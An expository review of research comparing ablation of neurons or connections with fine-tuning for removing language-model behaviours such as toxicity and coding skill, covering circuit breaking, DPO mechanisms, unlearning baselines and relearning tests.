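Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, removed connections between components instead of removing neurons. They divided GPT-2 Small into its attention heads, its feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. Each component takes as input the running sum of what earlier components have produced, and a connection is one earlier component's contribution to one later component's input. The model has 11,611 such connections. Ablating one removes the contribution from that later component's input only, and other components still receive it.

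To choose which connections to cut, they gave each one a number w between 0 and 1. The later component receives

w × (actual value) + (1 − w) × (replacement value)

Gradient descent then adjusted all the w's to minimise

(loss on ordinary text) − α × (loss on toxic text) + (penalty for the number of cuts)

At the end, they rounded each w to 0 or 1. This made 12 cuts when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the mean. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from highly toxic posts on the message board 4chan.

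One of the baselines, joint fine-tuning, minimised the same expression without the penalty, using the same α as the 12-cut model. So the main difference is that gradient descent could change all the model's weights in joint fine-tuning, but only 11,611 switches for the 12-cut model.

Li, Davies and Nadeau give a reason to expect the switches to do better. Ordinary web pages contain some toxic text, so training with the expression pushes the model to predict toxic text well in web pages but badly in the toxic posts in the training set. If all its weights can change, the model can do both by memorising those posts. With only 11,611 switches to adjust, it has much less capacity to memorise them.

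They also tried task-vector negation and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on toxic text and has no term for ordinary text. The table gives their losses as perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Perplexity, ordinary text | Perplexity, ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 0.944 | 71 | 101 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 4.4 million | 99 million |
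| Task vector negated | 0.351 | 0.631 | 84 | 113 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 69 | 1,639 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 72 | 102 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 65 | 91 |

Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity and slightly improved the model's predictions on ordinary text. The only damage was that the model became incoherent when ordinary text followed toxic text. The 12 cuts caused almost no damage anywhere but left more than half the toxicity, even on the worst prompts.

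These results don't settle which method is better, because the two edits changed the model by such different amounts. A shorter fine-tuning run, or one with a smaller α, might have reached a toxicity of 0.3 with little damage. Li, Davies and Nadeau acknowledge that stronger baselines would help. A control with 12 random cuts would help too.

They also write that the 12-cut model beat task-vector negation on every measure, but by their own figures task-vector negation did more to raise the loss on toxic text, which was the stated goal. It raised the loss from 4.954 to 5.357, compared with 5.027 for the 12 cuts. With 84 cuts the loss fell to 4.895. Both sets of cuts reduced how much toxic text the model wrote without making it much worse at predicting such text.

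### How strong was the fine-tuning?

Gradient ascent is a poor representative of fine-tuning. It makes the forget set less likely, but its updates don't shrink once an answer is very unlikely, so training can keep distorting the model long after the skill is gone. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes the usual outcome as a collapse in which the model loses related abilities and often writes gibberish.

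A more recent method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), deals with this by weakening the push as the model forgets. Let r be the current probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability in the original model. NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step for that answer by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. Representation misdirection (RMU), another alternative, disturbs the model's internal activity on the forget set while training it to keep its activity on other text close to the original. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists several refinements of these ideas, including a simpler version of NPO. Neither of the two toxicity comparisons above includes any of these methods, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

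Task-vector negation is a better baseline than gradient ascent, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) still includes it, alongside gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. But a model that trains on toxic comments also learns other things, such as how people write comments, and subtracting the whole task vector removes some of that too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain negation lowers performance on general knowledge and reasoning.

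To fix this, they subtract only the part of the vector that is specific to toxicity. They compare task vectors from several datasets and look for directions that all of them change. For two task vectors, they multiply the matrices that project onto the directions each one affects. They count directions that the product leaves nearly unchanged (an eigenvalue above 0.85) as shared, and the rest as unique. Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity by 47% on the ToxiGen benchmark and preserved performance on general knowledge. Plain negation is therefore a fairly weak baseline for other methods to match or beat.

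Preference training is another option. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) finds that DPO, a common form of preference training, and a direct weight edit against toxicity have similar effects on word probabilities from layer to layer.

An experiment on images shows most clearly how a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of pruning over fine-tuning. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make an image classifier forget rockets and keep 99 other classes. Pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Fine-tuning on just the other classes left accuracy on rockets at 60.1% and lowered the rest to 85.5%, but nothing in that training discouraged the model from recognising rockets. A method that did train against rockets, by having the model imitate an incompetent one, also reached zero and kept 87.6% on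 the rest. Pruning still did best, but it beat this method by only about 2 points on the other classes, whereas it had beaten fine-tuning by 60 points on rockets.

### Whole neurons, single weights and gradients

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried harder to give each method its best settings for removing Python coding skill. An automated search ran hundreds of trials per method, each with the same amount of computation. To limit side effects equally for every method, the search rejected any trial in which the loss on Wikipedia text rose by more than 0.05, which is about a 5% rise in perplexity.

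An appendix compares three approaches. Ablating the feed-forward neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text, much as in selective pruning, worked worst. Ablating single weights was "dramatically better". Each weight's score was the activity of the unit it reads from times the activity of the unit it feeds into. Ordinary gradient-based training did better still.

Single weights might be a better target than whole neurons. Suppose a neuron's reading vector is (2, 1), and the first input number is high on code while the second is high on arithmetic. Deleting the neuron removes its response to both. Setting only the 2 to zero removes the response to code and keeps the response to arithmetic. Gradient descent can be more selective still, because it can reduce the 2 by any amount and adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, which a score based on activity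 doesn't measure.

Sondej and colleagues conclude that intervening on neurons is not granular enough. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They give no figures for the two kinds of ablation. They tested only Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights and is tiny even by the standards of this research, and a small model may have to use each neuron for more purposes than a large one does. They also scored the methods after a fixed amount of retraining on Python, so the ranking reflects both how selective the removal was and how well it lasted. Almost every method could remove the skill at first, but retraining usually restored it immediately. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this kind of recovery to neurons that learn to suppress knowledge without removing it.

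Their experiments with gradients also suggest that fine-tuning works better when it changes only selected weights. Changing only the weights that neurons read with gave the best results, while changing the weights they write with did more damage to general performance. In their final method, a training step can change a weight only if the change is expected to also improve predictions on the retain set. About half the weights pass this test at any time. Fine-tuning can therefore select individual weights without anyone having to decide which neurons hold the skill.

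### Editing activity without training

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested selective pruning on newer models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Removing mathematics while keeping Python worked, but when the goal was to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models wrote nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons, or about 30 neurons in a model with 300,000. Together with the collapse of Llama 2, this suggests that a few neurons in such models are essential to everything and that a ratio of activities can select them by mistake. The retain set may have contributed, because it contained only mathematics problems and so gave little information about what else a neuron was for.

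Li, Sun and Weng propose two alternatives that need no training. The first, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's activity only when it looks typical of the unwanted skill. They measure the neuron's input to f (the product kᵢ · x) on both kinds of text and fit a bell curve to each set of values, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for the forget set, and μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. If a new value v fits the first curve better, they usually replace it with

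μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 on mathematics with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the average for code, so its replacement is one standard deviation below the average for mathematics, or −1. The probability of making the replacement depends on how much better the curve for code fits the value than the curve for mathematics does. Here it is about 0.97. A value near 0 fits the curve for mathematics better and is left unchanged, so the model can still use the neuron for mathematics, which deletion would prevent.

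This worked better than pruning for removing Python, but it still had trouble with overlapping skills. English, Spanish and Hindi could be removed fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language.

The second method, Key Space Detection, checks the activity of a whole layer at once. If every neuron's activity is within a set number of standard deviations of its average on the forget set, the program stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. For most tasks, performance on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%. These are the best results in the study, but the skill remains in the model, and anyone who can run the model without the check can still use it.

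Each number in the study is the best of three runs. Li, Sun and Weng ran no fine-tuning baseline. One of their charts rates fine-tuning as failing to maintain a model's overall capability, but that rating doesn't come from their own experiments.

Pruning is also used on models that handle both images and text. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) includes as a baseline MANU, a pruning method that uses nearly the same ratio as selective pruning. The paper's fine-tuning baselines include training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set.

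*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares two ways to choose which neurons to zero. Choosing neurons as part of a path through the layers gave the best results at about 512 neurons per layer, while choosing them one by one needed about 8,192 per layer to come close. Choosing neurons poorly can therefore make ablation look much worse than it has to.

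Weak baselines can also make ablation look less effective than it is. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) proposes erasing part of a model and then repairing it with further training. It compares this method with a pruning baseline that protects the 1% of neurons with the largest weights and resets a random fifth of the others. The baseline doesn't try to find the neurons behind the unwanted behaviour, so its results are weak evidence of what targeted ablation could do.

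### Practical differences

Ablation's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute than fine-tuning. Pochinkov and Schoots cite an estimate that unlearning by fine-tuning and related methods takes 2% to 9% as much compute as retraining the model. That is probably too high for a large language model, because its original training can involve trillions of tokens and a fine-tuning run may use only a few thousand examples. Still, fine-tuning has to compute gradients and usually needs several attempts to find good settings.

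| | Ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Pochinkov and Schoots scored neurons on samples of 100,000 token predictions. | Li, Davies and Nadeau used toxic posts and 10,000 samples of ordinary text. |
| Computation | Pochinkov and Schoots needed only forward passes to choose neurons, on one consumer graphics card. | Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of training trials to find good settings for each method. |
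| Side effects | Pochinkov and Schoots lost 20% of accuracy on general text for an 80% fall on code, and Llama 2 could collapse at the second step. | Li, Davies and Nadeau found damage everywhere with gradient ascent, but only after toxic text with joint fine-tuning. |
| Granularity | Sondej and colleagues found whole neurons too coarse and single weights much better. | Sondej and colleagues could choose, weight by weight, which changes to allow. |
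| Reversibility | Li, Davies and Nadeau make their cuts while the model runs, so switching them off restores the original. | Damirchi and colleagues add or subtract task vectors, so adding back a subtracted vector restores the original. |
| Adding a behaviour | Pochinkov and Schoots say that pruning can isolate a skill but not improve it. | Damirchi and colleagues report that adding eight task vectors raised average accuracy on eight image tasks from 48.1% to 69.0%. |

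## Does fine-tuning switch off the neurons that ablation would remove?

Fine-tuning only partly switches off these neurons, at least in the case researchers have studied most closely. When preference training makes a model less toxic, the neurons that promote toxic words become less active, but their weights hardly change, and much of the improvement comes from very small shifts in tens of thousands of other neurons. Other training objectives produce more concentrated changes, so the answer also depends on the kind of fine-tuning.

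### Training on preferred and rejected answers

The toxicity experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its training data consists of prompts with two continuations each, one preferred and one rejected. DPO also keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. Write w for the prompt, y₊ for the preferred continuation and y₋ for the rejected one, and let π and π_ref be the probabilities that the trained model and the frozen copy give to a continuation. Two ratios measure how far training has moved the model:

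P = π(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w)

N = π(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w)

Both start at 1. The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The loss falls when P grows relative to N. It can fall even if both continuations become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more.

Differentiating the loss gives the change that one gradient step makes to the weights:

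ηβs × (gradient of log π(y₊ | w) − gradient of log π(y₋ | w)), with s = N^β / (P^β + N^β)

So each step makes the preferred continuation more likely and the rejected one less likely, and whatever the two have in common, such as grammar and subject, roughly cancels. The factor s weakens the push as training succeeds. Suppose every token of a 20-token toxic continuation becomes half as likely, while the preferred continuation stays where it was. Then N is about one in a million, and with β = 0.1 the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2. (If P stays at 1, s is half the multiplier in negative preference optimisation, which in effect keeps only the rejected half of DPO.)

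### The bypass account

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 feed-forward neurons, or 98,304 neurons in total. To find the toxic neurons, they trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe is a single direction in the residual stream, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out comments. They then ranked the neurons by how closely the vector each one writes, vᵢ, aligns with this direction. The top-ranked vectors raise the scores of swear words and insults.

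GPT-2 generated the training data by continuing each Wikipedia sentence twice, once normally and once with the probe steering it toward toxic text. This gave 24,576 pairs, though the loss stopped improving after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose a little, from 21.7 to 23.3.

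DPO barely changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared each part of the model before and after DPO and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 everywhere, including in the toxic neurons, which means that the weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction. But the toxic neurons had become less active, and since their reading vectors were practically unchanged, the cause had to be a change in their input. On Lee and colleagues' account, the earlier layers now add a small offset to the running sum, enough to move it out of the range that activates the toxic neurons, so the model bypasses these neurons but keeps them intact.

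They were surprised to find that the vectors the earlier neurons write had mostly moved in the *opposite* direction from the offset. This happens because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, lets slightly negative activity through, and about 87% of the neurons in this model have negative activity on average. Negative activity flips whatever the neuron writes, so changing its vector in the opposite direction from the offset moves its output in the same direction as the offset. The formula for a gradient step gives the same result. The step changes vᵢ by −η f(kᵢ · x) δ, and the neuron multiplies that change by its activity f(kᵢ · x), so its contribution changes by −η f(kᵢ · x)² δ. The square is never negative, so every neuron with nonzero activity helps to lower the loss.

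Each neuron's contribution can be tiny. If a neuron's activity is −0.1 and its vector moves by 0.01, the output changes by only 0.001, but a thousand such changes in the same direction add up to 1.

To check their account, Lee and colleagues took the model after DPO and multiplied the reading vectors of its seven most toxic neurons by 10 so these neurons would respond strongly again. Toxicity went back up to 0.458.

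### Switching the toxic neurons off directly

If DPO works by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, switching those neurons off in the original model should have about the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, using the same model, prompts and probe.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
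| 100 most toxic neurons zeroed | 0.403 | 21.99 |
| 1,000 most toxic neurons zeroed | 0.436 | 27.34 |
| 200 most toxic neurons with positive activity zeroed | 0.366 | 21.83 |
| 1,000 most toxic neurons with positive activity zeroed | 0.320 | 30.04 |
| All quietened toxic neurons set to their activity after DPO | 0.335 | 21.69 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Zeroing 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity less than zeroing 100, again because of negative activity. A toxic neuron with slightly negative activity makes toxic output slightly less likely, and zeroing the neuron removes that effect. When Yang and colleagues left such neurons alone, ablation worked better, but its effect never much exceeded half of DPO's, and by then perplexity had risen by more than a third.

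The second-to-last row is the fairest test, because DPO doesn't reduce these neurons' activity to zero. The researchers instead set each quietened toxic neuron to its average activity in the model after DPO, a technique called activation patching. Toxicity fell by 0.118, compared with 0.245 for DPO itself, so by this measure the quietened neurons account for almost half of the effect. However, "toxic" in this row covers every neuron whose vector points even slightly toward the probe's direction, which is far more than a few neurons.

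Yang and colleagues also question the check with seven neurons. Multiplying the reading vectors by only 2 made the model more toxic (0.487) than it had been before DPO, so the factor of 10 goes well beyond undoing what DPO did. In their rerun, the factor of 10 also raised perplexity to 37.3, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported 23.3. The check shows that these neurons can make the model toxic, but not that DPO reduces toxicity by quietening them.

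### Where the rest comes from

The next step was to divide the change among all the neurons. For neuron i, Yang and colleagues computed

(aᵢ vᵢ before DPO − aᵢ vᵢ after DPO) · t

where aᵢ is the neuron's average activity and t is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A positive result means that the neuron now writes less toxicity. The sum over all the positive results was 48.0. Many neurons had moved the other way, however, and after subtracting those the net reduction was only 7.2.

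They sorted the neurons that had moved the right way into four groups:

| Vector the neuron writes | Change in activity | Share of the 48.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Less positive | 31.8% |
| Anti-toxic (points away from t) | Less negative | 37.3% |
| Toxic | More negative | 30.9% together with the next row |
| Anti-toxic | More positive | |

Only the first group fits the description of toxic neurons being switched off. Its 31.8% is a share of the gross reduction, and 31.8% of 48.0 is about 15, more than twice the net reduction. One could equally say that the quietened neurons accounted for the whole net reduction and that the other changes roughly cancelled out. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, another version of the study, puts the share at 4.9%, so the argument shouldn't rely much on either figure.

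Patching is better evidence, because it measures what the model writes. Setting only the first group of neurons to its post-DPO activity lowered toxicity to 0.335, and setting the first two groups lowered it to 0.239. Setting all four lowered it to 0.114, well below the 0.208 that DPO reached, probably because this leaves out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward more toxicity. Patching the four groups together lowered toxicity by 0.339, more than the 0.199 total from patching each group separately.

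*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) is the later, fuller and more reliable version of the study. It added Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and Andrew Lee, the lead author of the bypass account, joined as a co-author. The bypass is real, but it explains only a minor part of DPO's effect. In this version, the 256 most toxic neurons of each model were patched, which is much closer to the original claim about a few neurons. They account for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect, depending on the model. Even the low figure is far more than a proportional share, since 256 neurons are less than 0.3% of the total in any of the four models.

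### How small shifts add up

DPO changed the activity of neurons throughout each of the four models. In GPT-2 medium, 58.5% of the neurons wrote less toxicity after DPO and 41.5% wrote more. In the three larger models, only 51.8% to 53.0% wrote less. There was practically no correlation between how toxic a neuron's vector was and how its activity changed (0.004 or less in every model).

So from the behaviour of any one neuron, the change looks close to random. But a small majority is worth a lot when there are this many neurons. In GPT-2 medium, 57,501 neurons moved the right way and 40,803 the wrong way. If all the movements were the same size, the surplus would have the effect of 16,698 neurons moving together. Pure chance would typically give a surplus of about 300 in one direction or the other. (This treats the neurons as independent, which they aren't, but the gap is large enough that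 it hardly matters.)

Yang and colleagues tested the idea by imitating fine-tuning without training the model. They sorted neurons into four groups, now using only each neuron's vector and the sign of its normal activity. Within each group, they took the 55% of neurons whose vectors lined up best with the probe and changed each neuron's activity by 1% in the direction that would reduce toxicity.

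| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Four groups patched | After the 1% edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

GPT-2 medium starts at 0.545 here and at 0.453 in the earlier version, so scores are comparable only within a table. The 1% edit matched or beat DPO in all four models and left perplexity almost unchanged. However, it reduced the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones. In Llama, this overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO kept it at 0.221. The researchers also chose 1% and 55% after trying several combinations. Even so, the result is striking because toxicity fell by half or more without any neuron's activity changing by more than a hundredth.

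In the opposite test, patching only the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way raised toxicity in GPT-2 medium to 0.853, as expected.

All of this reduces toxicity to one direction, which is a weakness. Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, one for strong swear words, one for milder insults and one for sexual terms. About 75% of the model's neurons pointed toward at least one of the three and away from another. Whether such a neuron counts as toxic depends on which kind of toxicity the researcher means, and the four groups would look different for each. The patching results don't depend on the probe describing toxicity completely, but the choice of neurons to patch does depend on the probe.

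Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the change so thinly because part of the objective holds the model close to the frozen copy. A large change to a few neurons would disrupt the model's behavior on ordinary text, whereas thousands of tiny changes can be arranged to matter mainly where the two continuations differ. They didn't train a model without the constraint to test this conjecture.

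### A wrapper around an old skill

They contrast their result with an earlier one in which fine-tuning made a far more compact change. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small artificial tasks so that they would know exactly which skills a model had before fine-tuning. They built some models without training, using Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. These models count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They trained others from scratch on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

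They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data they planted a shortcut by making the count of the new letter always exceed the count of the old one by a fixed amount. If every string has exactly two more "b"s than "a"s, a model that already counts "a" can give the right answer by adding 2. It will look as though it has learned to count "b", but it will fail on any string where the pattern doesn't hold.

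If the old skill computes C(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where g is a small extra step that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. When the old skill was useful only as a shortcut for the new task, they could often find the wrapper in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model. Pruning a few weights or neurons removed the wrapper, and the model then could no longer do the new task and went back to performing the old one. A probe could still read the old answer from the fine-tuned model's internal activity, and brief retraining on the original data revived the old skill.

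In these models, fine-tuning left the old neurons active and added something after them. Ablation after fine-tuning can therefore restore a behaviour if the removed neurons had been suppressing it. Someone running an ablation study on such a model could easily conclude that the pruned neurons suppress counting, which would be true of the fine-tuned model but meaningless for the original.

It is hard to know how far this carries over to large models. Jain and colleagues found supporting results in language models trained on simple children's stories, but most of their evidence comes from counting letters, and GPT-2 learned its toxicity in training rather than having it compiled in with Tracr. The original mechanisms survived fine-tuning in both the counting and the toxicity experiments. Fine-tuning added a compact step late in the model in the counting experiments, and a faint change spread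 through every layer in the toxicity experiments.

### Training that aims at internal activity

DPO's objective refers only to the probabilities of whole continuations, and any internal change that shifts those probabilities will do. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used the same kind of pairs with an objective that refers to internal activity. Their method, REPO, attaches a small classifier to the last layer. For each token, the classifier tries to tell from the model's internal vector whether the token belongs to a toxic continuation or a harmless one, and the language model trains to make it fail. The combined objective for the language model is to minimise

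α × (change in predictions on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (classifier's loss)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term prevents the model from fooling the classifier by ruining everything.

REPO and DPO reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity similarly on prompts that provoke toxic text, from 0.513 to 0.206 with REPO and to 0.224 with DPO, but their internal changes were quite different. In the example that Sepahvand and colleagues plot for GPT-2 small, REPO changed the model's activity mostly in the later layers and almost only at the toxic words, while DPO's changes were fainter and spread over more words and layers. REPO's changes seem to be concentrated because it applies the classifier to single tokens. When the researchers averaged the activity over segments of text before applying the classifier, the changes spread out and the detoxification got worse.

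They also plotted how much each neuron's activity changed against how toxic its vector was. The curve was U-shaped for every method, with the largest changes in neurons that promote toxicity or oppose it and little change in those in between. REPO changed the activity of the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did.

A U-shape in the size of the shifts is compatible with the finding that DPO's shifts had no correlation with toxicity. Yang and colleagues calculated that correlation using signed shifts (plus or minus), so it can be zero even if the neurons at both ends of the U move further than the rest, as long as they don't move consistently up or down.

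With REPO, fine-tuning does concentrate on the neurons that an ablation would select. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from more precise targeting, because REPO also changed the weights more overall, and larger changes usually produce larger shifts in the neurons that respond to toxic text. Sepahvand and colleagues didn't ablate or patch these neurons, so their curve shows where activity changed but not how much of the detoxification came from those neurons. Their main claim for REPO is a separate one, that the toxicity is harder to bring back by retraining.

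### What deletion can't write

In the three-neuron layer used earlier, the input (1, 1) produced the contributions (2, 0) and (1, 1), so zeroing neurons can only give the outputs (3, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0). None of these has a negative first number, which is what it would take to push the unwanted token's score down. Changing v₁ from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) does this, giving (−1, 1). Holding neuron 1 at a negative constant would also work for this input, but it would add the same push to every other input. The last two of the four toxicity groups are a real example of such a downward push, since their neurons came to write against toxicity more strongly than before.

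*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner demonstration outside toxicity. It treats weight edits and pruning as two uses of a single ranking of neurons by importance. Pruning removes neurons from the bottom of the ranking, and weight edits repair the model by changing neurons at the top. An AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did both to a mathematical model with 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 feed-forward neurons. The pruning was meant to compress the model, so it targeted neurons that the model could do without. Ablation aimed at a behaviour has the reverse goal, so the study can't show whether the edits landed on the neurons that such an ablation would have picked.

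Even judged only as compression, the pruning didn't identify a unique set of neurons. Two of the runs removed 15% and 12.5% of the neurons with little loss in the agent's own tests, yet the two sets shared only 86 neurons. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,700. One run cut mainly from the last layers and the other mainly from the first.

The repair task was to bring the model's solutions to differential equations closer to a set of reference answers. In one run, the agent picked the 32 neurons with the largest gradients in each of two layers and used gradient descent to adjust only those 64 neurons' output vectors. This is fine-tuning confined to 98,304 weights. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference answers from 0 to 1, rose from 0.461 to 0.590 on second-order equations. It rose because the model adopted the references' notation, while the share of correct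 solutions fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of 4 problems out of 50.

As a control, Koltcov and colleagues changed the vectors of the same 64 neurons by the same amount in a random direction, and the score stayed at 0.457. Choosing the right neurons was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which came from what the edit made them output. Ablation can't control that.

On a second task, sorting short comments into seven emotions, the edits added more. Before editing, the model's answers were close to chance, with a macro-F1 score (which combines precision and recall for each emotion) of 0.100 out of 1. Edits to at most 131,072 weights raised this to between 0.396 and 0.451 on comments that the agent hadn't used. A standard regression did about as well (0.424) when the researchers wrote its coefficients into weights that the agent had selected, so little of the improvement may be due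 to the agent itself.

Another run on the equations used no gradient descent on the model's weights at all. The agent looked for a weighted combination of neurons in the last layer that was high exactly when the model was about to choose between two notations, and found one with 85 neurons. It then added the same vector u, which favours the references' notation, to what each of them writes:

vⱼ ← vⱼ + cⱼ u

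The extra output is u multiplied by the sum of cⱼaⱼ(x) over the 85 neurons. That sum is large when the extra output is needed and small otherwise, with false alarms in 0.3% of cases. None of the 85 has to be a "notation neuron", because the signal comes from their weighted sum. Each neuron also still produces its original output.

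## Which removal lasts when the model is trained again?

Neither ablation nor ordinary fine-tuning reliably removes a capability permanently. After the common fine-tuning methods for unlearning, a little more training usually restores most of the removed knowledge. Edits that ablate parts of neurons' weights have lasted better in two studies, but ablating whole neurons did worse than gradient-based training in the closest direct comparison.

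### What a relearning test compares

In a relearning test, researchers remove a capability, train the edited model briefly on related data, and measure how much of the capability returns and how fast. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes using the speed of relearning to measure how well unlearning worked.

The speed of recovery means little without a comparison, because retraining can also teach the capability anew. The right control is an otherwise identical model that never had the capability and goes through the same retraining. If A(t) is the edited model's accuracy after t steps of retraining and C(t) is the control's, only the difference A(t) − C(t) is evidence that something survived the removal. For example, if the edited model climbs from 5% to 60% in 100 steps and the control reaches 55%, nearly all of the recovery is new learning,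 whereas if the control reaches only 10%, most of the capability was still there.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal in similar terms. Fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain the forgotten material shouldn't teach that material to a model trained without it, but it tends to bring the material back in unlearned models. Many studies don't include a model trained without the material as a control, since that usually means training another model from scratch.

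In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that new learning can look like the return of old knowledge in a relearning test without a control. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before the 200 fictional authors in a popular unlearning benchmark were invented, so it can't have known anything about them. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 questions about these authors significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions, even though those were supposed to concern different authors. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to patterns in the questions that give away some of the answers.

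### Pruning the neurons for place names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what happens when a pruned model is retrained. They used three small models: DistilBERT (a reduced version of BERT), DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. The task was entity recognition, which means labelling the names of people, places, organisations and other things in news text. They first trained each model on about 15,000 labelled sentences for three epochs, or passes through the data.

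Lo and colleagues tried to remove the concept of place names. They ranked the neurons by how much their average activity differed, in either direction, between place names and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. These neurons seem to be the numbers in each layer's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. They place neuron 4148 of DistilBERT in layer 5, which fits 768 neurons per layer but not the 3,072 in each feed-forward layer.

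They then retrained the models on the original task for up to eight epochs. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

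After neurons were removed, DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognize entities, then regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941. But the original fine-tuning took only three epochs on the same kind of labelled examples, so it's not clear that the model relearned the task faster than it first learned it. The study didn't include a control network that was missing the same neurons but had never trained on entity recognition.

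In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the selected ones. Lo and colleagues say they expected this, but it suggests their selector missed many of the neurons the task depended on. In DistilBERT, labelling collapsed for every type of name, not just place names. Deleting any half of that model might have had the same effect, but they report no random control to test this.

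Lo and colleagues ranked the surviving neurons again after retraining to see where the concept had gone. In DistilBERT, the last of the six layers went from holding 22.1% of the high-ranking neurons to holding 9.0%, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, the concept spread out fairly evenly. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to use because two tables that appear to describe the same unedited model give different shares for its last layer, 25.8% and 7.0%. Every ranking has a top half, however weakly the model represents place names, so these shares show where the concept was strongest but not how much of it had returned.

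The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. Lo and colleagues compared the five words that most activated each neuron before and after retraining. One neuron in DistilBERT had responded to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro", and after two epochs it responded to "Congo" and "Delhi". Others became more polysemantic. After eight epochs, neuron 4148 still responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" but also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

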